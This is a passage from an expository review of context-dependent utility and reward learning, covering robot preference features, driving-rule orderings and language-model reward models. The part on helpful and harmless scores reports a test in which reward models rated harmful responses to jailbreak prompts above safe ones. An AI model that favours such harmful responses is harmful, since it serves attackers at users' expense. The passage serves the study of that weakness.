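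Forsey-Smerek and colleagues learn the calibrated features by asking people contextual feature queries. In an ordinary comparison, a person sees two scenes and picks the one she prefers, so her answer reflects all her concerns at once. A contextual feature query asks about only one feature. For example, it might ask in which scene the robot better respects the distance from the stove, given the context. She can pick either scene or answer that they are equal. If the stove is off in both scenes and the robot's hand is close to it in only one, an answer of "equal" shows that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off.

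The program fits φ′ by using it in place of utility in the exponential choice rule. It treats an answer of "equal" as a probability of one half, which brings the two values closer together. "Equal" answers count ten times as much as the others in the fit.

The queries can also compare scenes from different contexts, such as a hand near a warm stove and a hand farther from a hot one. None of the drivers in the pedestrian file had to compare across contexts, so the engineer couldn't put the two situations on one scale. Here the person's answers provide that scale, but they have no consequences for her.

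Asking about a single feature also helps separate the feature from its weight. Suppose the stove's distance starts to matter twice as much to her. The weight could have doubled, or the calibrated feature could now vary twice as much. Her preferences between scenes would be the same in both cases, but her answers about the stove alone are evidence about the feature.

### How much data the calibrated features save

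Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Simulated users answered 100 contextual queries for each of three features. The program then learned a new user's weights from a few ordinary comparisons. The rival programs had the same number of preliminary queries, but these were ordinary comparisons, so the programs had to pick up the effects of context for themselves. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted which of two unseen scenes the new user preferred:

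| Object carried | Calibrated features, 5 comparisons | Best rival, 5 comparisons | Calibrated features, 10 comparisons | Best rival, 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

When only one feature depended on the context, and the program knew which one, the advantage was as large as 15 percentage points.

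They report that the competing methods needed ten times as many comparisons from the new user to reach the same accuracy. This count excludes preliminary queries. If five comparisons replace 50, but the program needs 300 preliminary queries either way, the total for the first user falls only from 350 to 305. The saving grows when the robot can reuse the features for more users or tasks. The test also suited the method, because the simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, as the method assumes.

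Twelve real people then taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on the utensil's sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove, depending on the stove's heat. They answered 100 queries for each feature, which the instructions said would take eight to ten minutes. They then rated four unlabelled versions of each feature on a scale from 4 to 28. The version that ignored context averaged 12.3. Versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 answers averaged 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7, so the second 50 answers added little. Participants judged displays of the learned values and didn't see a robot act on them.

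Six participants gave some version of the rule "keep sharp things away", while the other six described five variations. One of them wanted a knife very far away, a fork at half an arm's length and a spoon no closer than a hand's length. Seven participants agreed in general terms about the stove, and five had their own preferences. One wanted the robot's hand farther from a hotter stove except when it was holding a spatula. Reusing a person's calibrated features is therefore safer for that person's next task than for someone else's.

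Constant weights can also be wrong for a single person. Suppose a pan catches fire and the fire blanket hangs beside the hot stove. If asked only about the stove, the woman would still say that the robot keeps a better distance when it is across the room. But she now wants the robot to ignore that concern and fetch the blanket. Her priorities have changed, and a robot with her usual weights might stay away.

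### Preferred distances that change

The distance from a hot stove is a simple case because farther is never worse. Two people riding side by side can be too close together or too far apart, and the best distance depends on the corridor. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, built a reward function for this case. A personal mobility vehicle carries one passenger along pedestrian paths, and they wanted two such vehicles to keep a formation in which the passengers could talk. They kept the weights constant and let the context change the preferred value of each feature:

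U = − Σ (weight / scale) × average |feature − preferred value in this context|

The average covers the next few seconds of a planned movement. The context includes the curve of the path, the distance to the nearest object and the position along the route. The scale makes features with different units comparable.

For example, the separation between the vehicles has a weight of 2 and a scale of 0.3 metres. Suppose the preferred separation is 1.4 metres in an open corridor and 1.1 metres beside a traffic cone. Riding 1.1 metres apart then has a penalty of 2 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 2 in the open corridor and none beside the cone. Riding 1.4 metres apart has no penalty in the open corridor and a penalty of 2 beside the cone. The ranking of the two separations reverses, so separation is not utility independent of the context. The penalty for missing the preferred value by a given amount stays the same.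 Speed has a weight of 3 and a scale of 0.2 metres per second, so an error of 0.3 metres in separation is always as bad as riding about 0.13 metres per second too slowly.

Morales and Ferreri fitted the weights to 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people, who talked as they drove around an indoor route with and without cones. At each sampled moment, the program generated possible movements for the next three seconds and treated the one closest to the driver's actual movement as the driver's choice. It then used the exponential rule to find the weights that made these choices most likely.

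To test whether the weights applied to other people, the researchers left out one pair at a time and fitted the weights to the other nine. The movement a left-out driver chose had an average rank of 0.898, where 1 is the top of the list and 0.5 is chance. With all the data, the model's typical probability for the driver's choice was about 3.5%, compared with 2.3% with equal weights and 0.8% by chance. Much of the improvement over chance therefore came from the features and their preferred values, not from fitting the weights.

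Even so, they changed several of the fitted weights before running the planner. Fitting weights to single moments can't reveal problems that build up over a whole run, such as two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place.

In simulation, the pair controlled by the planner spent more time than the human drivers in a formation suited to conversation, nearly abreast and less than 2 metres apart. Among the cones, the planner kept this formation for 61% or 69% of the time, depending on the direction of travel, compared with 34% and 36% for the drivers. In the clear corridor, it did so for 81% and 92% of the time, compared with 53% and 56% for the drivers.

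These results are an improvement if the drivers left the formation only because it was hard to hold, but they may have liked to vary it. They switched every few seconds between riding abreast, about 1.4 metres apart across the corridor, and riding on a close diagonal, with a sideways gap of about 0.65 metres. Position along the route explained less than a tenth of this variation. Because the reward function had a single preferred separation for each context, the simulated pair settled between the two formations, at about 1.16 metres. Morales and Ferreri consider this acceptable because the close diagonal was worse for conversation. Reproducing what the drivers did would require two preferred values in the same context and a rule for switching between them.

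### Changing the order of the rules

A vehicle on a public road has many more concerns to balance, and engineers may find it easier to rank them than to give each a weight. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) collected 19 rules for automated driving, on matters such as collisions, keeping to the correct side, distance from other road users and comfort. They grouped the rules and let the ranking of the groups change with the scenario.

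They turn an order into a number by giving each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. The error value of a journey is the sum of the weights of all the rules it breaks:

error = Σ 2ᵐ over the broken rules

Suppose "no collisions" is the top rule, one rule ranks below it, and two rules tie for last. Their weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A car that collides and breaks one of the bottom rules has an error value of 9. Breaking the top rule is worse than breaking all the others together, because 8 is more than 4 + 1 + 1.

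The weights represent the order, but their sizes are arbitrary. Weights of 1,000, 100, 1 and 1 would give the same order. The sizes matter when a car doesn't know what will happen. Suppose keeping course has a 5% chance of causing a collision and swerving is certain to break a bottom rule. With the first weights, the expected errors are 0.4 for keeping course and 1 for swerving, so the car should keep course. With the second weights, they are 50 and 1, so it should swerve. Chang and colleagues use error values to test driving programs, not to choose manoeuvres, but they average the values over many simulated journeys, so the averages also depend on these arbitrary sizes.

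To compare their order with human judgements, they used data that Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) published in *The Reasonable Crowd*. 65 experienced drivers watched pairs of videos of a simulated car driving through the same scenario in two different ways, and picked the more reasonable driving. The data cover 92 scenarios and 1,682 pairs, with about 24 judgements per pair. Helou and colleagues combined the judgements into a score for each video and used these scores to determine which video in each pair was preferred.

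The typical annotator agreed with the combined judgement on 84.1% of pairs, but agreement varied greatly between pairs. More than 90% of annotators made the same choice on 763 pairs, while the majority was 60% or less on 180. All 14 annotators who judged one pair agreed when comparing a serious breach of the clearance rule with a slight breach of the rule on keeping to the correct side. Annotators split 13 to 7 on another pair, which involved pedestrians on a crosswalk.

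Chang and colleagues chose a single default order for the rules. It put rules that directly affect safety first and road rules, such as keeping to the correct side, second. Rules that make driving safer, such as keeping clear of other road users, came third, followed by rules that make the car predictable and then precautions against future risks. This order matched 80.97% of the combined judgements. On repeated tests with separate training and test data, logistic regression, which gives Helou and colleagues' rules fixed weights, matched 79.1%. A random forest, which is more flexible and less transparent, matched 82.3%.

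Chang and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining disagreement reflects differences between people. Those differences can explain only part of it, because the combined judgement gives one answer for each pair, and a good rule could in principle match every answer however much individuals differ. Near-ties are harder to predict. If the answers to the 180 closest pairs were coin tosses, they would account for about five of the 19 percentage points.

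They then chose the best order for each scenario, always keeping the most direct safety rules at the top. Agreement rose to 85.08% when they allowed only swaps between neighbouring groups and to 85.97% when they allowed any swap. The second figure is equivalent to about 84 more correct pairs than the single order produced.

In one scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car, which can either keep course or change lanes to get farther away. Among the two groups that conflict, the default gives clearance a weight of 2 and predictability a weight of 1. Keeping course breaks the clearance rule and incurs a penalty of 2, while an abrupt lane change incurs a penalty of 1, so the default favours changing lanes. Most annotators wanted the car to keep course, because it was the pedestrians who had come too close. Swapping the two groups reverses the penalties, so keeping course has the lower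 one.

Chang and colleagues also suggest distinguishing distances that the car has reduced from those that a pedestrian has reduced. Redescribing the outcome this way might let a single order suit both kinds of case. However, the annotators watched complete videos, in which the pedestrians' movements were fixed in advance, so they could see how keeping course turned out. A car has to decide before it knows what the pedestrians will do, so it may need more clearance than someone judging the video afterwards would ask for.

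The gain of five percentage points is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Chang and colleagues describe no separate judgements for testing the scenario-specific orders. Each scenario has only about 18 pairs, and the four groups that can move have 24 possible orders. If four of the 18 pairs depend on which of two groups comes first, and the judgement on each is random, an order fixed in advance will match two of the four on average, while the better of the two orders, chosen afterwards, will match an average of 2.75. That is a gain of about four percentage points even though people have no preference between the groups. The pedestrian example makes it plausible that people's priorities vary, but a better test would choose each order from some of the pairs and check it on the rest.

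The definitions of the rules can matter as well as their order. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, the preferred video changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell to 78.95%. Reordering the rules can't correct a badly defined one. An order also can't allow a slight breach of an important rule to avoid a serious breach of a less important one, which weights can easily do.

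### Situations that were not in the data

Separate rewards give no guidance in a new situation unless the builder adds a way to predict the weights. The scenario-specific orders have the same limitation, because the best order for one of the 92 scenarios doesn't show which order to use in a new one. The car can fall back on the default, or an engineer can choose an order by judgement. Chang and colleagues suggest, for instance, that an ambulance on duty might put progress above road rules, and that a car with weak brakes should prioritize keeping its distance more.

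Calibrated features can fill gaps between contexts. A robot that has learned about a warm stove and a very hot one will estimate something in between for a hot one, which is sensible if the effect of heat is gradual. In the simulations, the effect changed abruptly at zero heat. With the stove off, any distance was fine, but at the slightest heat a position directly above it had a value of 0. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that the learned features didn't fully capture that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off or the cup is empty. They attribute this to random sampling, which can miss important situations. A heat drawn at random between 0 and 1 will almost never be exactly 0, so the program probably saw no examples of a stove that was off.

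Such a robot would make needless but safe detours. The learned features didn't fail this way in the study with real people, where "off" was one of the stove's eight settings. A builder who knows that a context is special can therefore include it deliberately instead of waiting for it to come up.

Morales and Ferreri calculate part of the context, including whether two vehicles fit side by side, from a map of the corridor. In a new building, their planner would need a new map but not necessarily new drivers. They tested it on four computer-generated arrangements of cones that nobody had driven through. In 24 runs, neither vehicle touched a wall or a cone, although two runs ended with one vehicle waiting while the other reversed out of a blocked corner.

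Separate safety rules, which no weight could override, allowed a vehicle to move only if it could still brake without hitting anything. These rules would also have constrained a planner with poor preferences, so the lack of collisions doesn't show that the learned preferences were right for the new layouts. The runs are evidence that the vehicles drove safely and made progress, but without human drivers to compare with, they don't show whether people would have wanted to ride that way.

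Fixed weights may also fail in a new place even if the preferred values are correct. Riding 20 centimetres outside one's lane might be a minor fault in a wide corridor but a serious one beside a flight of stairs. A builder could move the preferred position away from the stairs, but a constant weight would still penalize the same error equally in both places.

### People who differ in the same situation

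The structures so far usually give one answer for each context, although the annotators and the kitchen participants often disagreed. Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026), in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, instead predict how preferences are spread across people in a given context. If there are finitely many possible preferences, the model is

P(choice | X) = Σ P(choice | preferences) × P(preferences | X)

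Their example is a ride-hailing company that has to predict which routes its drivers will take. Suppose a motorway takes 20 minutes and a back road 24. In heavy rain, half the drivers would accept up to one extra minute of driving to avoid the motorway, and the other half would accept up to six. The first group takes the motorway and the second takes the back road, so the average journey lasts 22 minutes. A model that used only the average of 3.5 minutes would predict that everyone takes the motorway and arrives in 20 minutes.

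In dry weather, perhaps only a fifth of the drivers dislike the motorway that much. The average journey then lasts 20.8 minutes. The weather changes how common each preference is, though both kinds of driver are present in wet and dry weather.

Hudson and colleagues tested their method on artificial road networks. They gave the program the features of the roads and the share of simulated drivers who used each one, and it learned to predict the spread of preferences in new networks. They then used the predictions to assign drivers to passengers in a way that limited the worst delays. They measured surprise as the squared difference between the predicted and true average cost of an assignment. Their method reduced surprise by a factor of 2.4 to 114 compared with a method that was given the true average preferences but ignored the variation around them, and by a factor of 1.6 to 25 compared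 with the leading methods that allowed for variation. The test used only simulated drivers, so it isn't clear how large the gain would be in practice.

A distribution of preferences could represent the mobility vehicles' two formations better than a single preferred distance. It would predict how often pairs ride close together or abreast, but not when they switch. Each of the ten pairs spent between 38% and 60% of its time in the close formation, so the variation was mostly within pairs rather than between people with different tastes.

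If half of all drivers take the back road in the rain, that share doesn't show whether the same people take it every time or each driver takes it on half of her rainy trips. A company that wants only the average arrival time can ignore the difference, but it matters for a robot that works for one person, because she may always want a knife kept very far away, or may want that only on days when her children are in the kitchen. To find out, the builder has to record who gave each answer and ask the same person more than once.

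## Reward models for language models, where the prompt is the context

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text in response to a prompt. The prompt is the context and the response is the outcome. Users can ask for anything, so developers can't list the contexts in advance the way a robot builder can list the settings of a stove. To learn which responses people prefer, developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). Because the score depends on the prompt as well as the response, the reward model is already a context-relative utility function.

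### Learning from pairs of responses

Developers show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how they fit a reward model to the answers. It starts as a language model with an extra layer that turns the text into a single number. The developers assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, which is the exponential rule with β set to 1:

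P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

If the two responses score 3 and 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that a person will prefer the first. The penalty for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. Here, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose the first response and 2.13 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty.

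The scores then guide the chatbot's training, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

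### A free number for every prompt

As with the drivers, exponential choice leaves one constant undetermined in each context, and here each prompt is a context. A developer could add any number f(x) to the score of every response to prompt x without changing any predicted comparison. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such an f(x).

Suppose that people have compared a clear response with a vague one for each of two prompts, and preferred the clear one 88% of the time. Both of these sets of scores fit:

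| Prompt | Response | Scores, version 1 | Scores, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | clear | 2 | 7 |
| | vague | 0 | 5 |
| Can my landlord keep my deposit? | clear | 2 | 2 |
| | vague | 0 | 0 |

In version 1, the two clear responses are equally good. In version 2, even the vague response about eggs is better than the clear one about the deposit. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't show which version is right, because nobody compares a response about eggs with one about deposits.

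This is harmless for many purposes. A developer who generates 16 responses to one prompt and keeps the best will keep the same one under either version. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that equivalent reward functions lead to the same ideal chatbot in RLHF. That chatbot gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. The same number added to every score for a prompt therefore cancels, as it does in the choice rule. If the chatbot originally wrote the clear and vague egg responses equally often and β is 1, it should write the clear one 88% of the time after training under both versions.

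The free numbers matter when someone compares responses to different prompts. A developer may want to keep the best 30% of a large collection of responses as training material, or have the chatbot pass a question to a human whenever its response scores below 4. With version 2, the chatbot would then send out vague advice about eggs and withhold clear advice about deposits.

### Selecting responses across prompts

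In practice, training can't freely set a separate number for each prompt, because the same weights produce all the scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether the resulting numbers were useful. It took 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and used each of six reward models to select the top 30% of all the responses together. The selected responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33. Random selection would have given an average of 2.83, and selection by the human ratings themselves would have given 3.73.

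The researchers then generated 12 more responses to each prompt and subtracted their average score from the scores of the original four. This didn't change the order of the four responses to each prompt, but the quality of the selection fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Two current chatbots that rated the responses directly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points.

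Three of the six reward models were trained only on pairwise preferences, which don't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt. That level still contained information, probably because a network that has learned to give vague writing lower scores does so for every prompt. If all four responses to a prompt are vague, they all get low scores.

Developers who have ratings can also train a reward model to match the average rating for each prompt. Suppose that people rated two responses to a prompt 4 and 2, and the model scores them 2 and 0. The gap between the scores is already right, so training on gaps alone would change nothing. Training on averages as well would add a penalty of (1 − 3)² = 4, because the model's average is 1 and the raters' is 3. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with the correct averages, with averages shuffled between prompts,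 and with none. At the larger of two model sizes, the model with correct averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than the model without averages did, and 0.11 points higher than the model with shuffled averages did. The model without averages was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, getting 76.1% of pairs right instead of 75.3%. The usual benchmarks test only this kind of ranking, so a developer who relied on them would have chosen the model without averages, even though it selected lower-rated responses.

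In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used people's follow-up messages in real chatbot conversations instead of paying for ratings. They had a language model sort these messages by how satisfied the user seemed, and kept about 186,000 cases at four levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. They tested the resulting reward model on 948 further conversations by measuring how often it scored a response that pleased its user above one that displeased another user. It did better than several models trained on pairs of responses.

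The test favoured their model because the training and test conversations came from the same source and were sorted in much the same way. On the *Poolwise* ratings, it selected responses averaging 3.24, no better than the others. Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of quality, because people complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected only 572 such cases, but without the corrections, the smaller version of their model ranked a proper refusal first in 28.5% of test cases instead of 90.4%.

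Ratings determine the free numbers only if raters use the scale the same way for every prompt. About a quarter of the variation in the *Poolwise* ratings lay between prompts, but in a later collection from the same series, almost none of it did. The raters, the instructions and the sources of the responses all differed, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski couldn't determine the cause. Perhaps the later raters judged each response against what could reasonably be expected for that prompt. Thresholds also transferred poorly. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in half of the original collection kept 46% to 60% of those in the later one.

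Better selection may not produce a better chatbot, and a preliminary attempt to train one on the two selections showed no difference. Helpfulness scores also leave out what is at stake, so perfect advice about boiling an egg would get a 4, the same as perfect advice about chest pain.

### Raters who want different things

The prompt is context that the reward model can read, but the model usually can't see who made the comparison or what instructions that person had. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input. In one of its examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of the company's customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from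 low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

They proved that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen response from the same set, counting a comparison with itself as one half:

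BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ P(a preferred to b), added up over all n responses b

The fit sets each response's score so that its predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins against the same competitors, so the response with more actual wins gets the higher score.

The result can differ from the average utility even when the majority is on the side of the average. Suppose that 60% of the raters are eligible for the grant, that everyone always picks the response she values more, and that the three possible responses have these utilities:

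| Response about | Eligible raters (60%) | Other raters (40%) | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Pell Grant | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| deadlines | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.63 |
| essay tips | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.30 |

The grant response has the highest average utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. Its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57. Only 40% of raters prefer the response about deadlines to the grant response, but all raters prefer it to the essay tips, so its count is (0.5 + 0.4 + 1) / 3 = 0.63. If we set the score for the essay tips at 0, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for the grant response and 1.55 for the one about deadlines. These scores predict that 42% of raters will prefer the grant response to the one about deadlines, but 60% do.

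Without the essay tips, the grant response would come first. Adding a response that no rater likes best therefore reverses the order of the other two, even though no rater's preferences depend on which responses are available. The rule also rewards dishonesty, because the eligible raters could make the grant response win by falsely claiming to prefer essay tips to deadlines, which would lower the count for deadlines to 0.43.

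A different fitting method wouldn't solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 0 to every rater, and a second is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If the second response were instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1. Raters would split evenly in both cases, so comparisons alone can't show which response is better on average.

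Raters who make random errors reveal something about the strength of their preferences, but the standard fit uses this information poorly. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the fit recovers a weighted average of people's utilities in which strong preferences get less weight. The weight comes from the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is about 0.20 where two utilities differ by 1 and 0.018 where they differ by 4. The drop is large enough that a rater with the larger gap would affect the result less than a rater with the smaller one.

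Pooling is harmless for pairs of responses that every group of raters ranks the same way, because the preferred response also has the higher Borda count. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this fact to argue that a reward fitted to a varied crowd can still pick up a concern for safety that everyone shares. The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real data are sparse and networks have to generalise across prompts, so the rule they follow is less clear. The ranking also depends on which pairs are compared. If the company mostly compared the grant response with the one about deadlines, the grant response would come out ahead.

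### Prompts that the chatbot can't tell apart

The kind of prompt can itself become hidden context if a chatbot has to choose its approach before it knows which approach the prompt needs. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a model that has to use the same strategy for every query. These numbers fit the pattern of their example:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility |
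|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C might be to check every step of the reasoning, which makes the response slightly tedious but reliable. It is the best strategy overall but never gives the best response to any single query. Strategy A has the highest Borda count, so RLHF would choose it.

The problem arises because the comparisons leave out the size of the differences, and C loses narrowly to A twice but beats it easily once. The free number for each prompt doesn't cause the problem, since adding 5 to everything in the first column would raise all three totals equally. The car that had to commit before it could see the pedestrian had the same problem. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method using only error-free comparisons can avoid it in every case. In the worst cases, the best achievable utility exceeds the trained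 model's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

### Helpful and harmless in a single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public set of comparisons to test the effect of hidden context. Raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the standard could be inferred from the prompts, because most of those in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the standard, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then fitted reward models based on Llama 2, another language model.

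The test of these reward models used 187 "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, each paired with one safe response and one harmful one. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, and one trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 3.7%. A model trained on both kinds of label, with nothing to mark which was which, did so in 25.1%.

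As a remedy, they proposed learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the network gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

Φ[(μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A response that raters disagree about tends to get a large σ. A cautious developer can then rank responses by a low point in the distribution, such as the score that only 1% of it falls below. Suppose a safe response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a harmful but helpful one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The harmful response has the higher mean, but its 1% point is −1.5, compared with −0.2 for the safe one.

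Another version, which spreads the probability over ten possible scores, gave the best results:

| Training data and score | Harmful response scored higher | Correct choice of the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean of ten-score distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, 1% point of ten-score distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

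The mean of the distribution did worse than an ordinary score, so the improvement came from the caution. But caution penalises every response that people disagree about, whatever the reason. In the admissions example, the grant response is worth 10 or 0 and the deadlines response is always worth 3, so a cautious developer would still rank deadlines first. Caution works much better for harmful instructions than for the students in the paper's opening example.

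### Telling the reward model who is asking

A more direct solution is to give the reward model the missing context. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) does this with a formula that multiplies features of the rater by features of the response. Mentioning the grant could then add 3 to the score for an eligible student and subtract 1 for anyone else. Without information about the rater, the formula becomes an ordinary reward function with the same weights for everyone.

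Developers often don't know which facts about a person matter, so more recent methods use her earlier choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a network to predict which response a type of person will prefer, given other comparisons by people of that type. For example, a student who has picked advice on cheap textbooks over advice on campus tours may also want to hear about grants. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), the example comparisons share a standard of judgement, such as a preference for short responses. The reward model estimates a distribution for the probability that one response will beat another, so a developer can distinguish a confident estimate of 50% from an uncertain one.

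A reward model may not use the context it is given. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test in which researchers put a user's past comparisons into the prompt, then reversed all the labels so that they described someone with the opposite tastes. The reward model's scores hardly changed. Such a model could still look accurate on average if most users agreed with one another, so developers should include the reversal in their tests. The researchers propose adjusting a small set of the network's weights for each user, with a rule designed to follow the direction of that user's preferences. Their theory shows that the rule can capture this direction, but a new user still has to make some comparisons first.

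Even a reward model that used context perfectly would learn each group's preferences on a separate scale. It could serve an eligible student and a well-off one correctly, but the company would still have to decide what to tell a visitor it knows nothing about. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, asks whether the goal should be average utility, the utility of a subgroup, personalised utility or some robust combination. If the company chooses the average, it needs to know how the value of the grant information to those who need it compares with the small annoyance to everyone else. It could ask students how many minutes of unwanted reading they would accept to avoid missing a grant, but would then have to assume a minute is worth the same to each of them.
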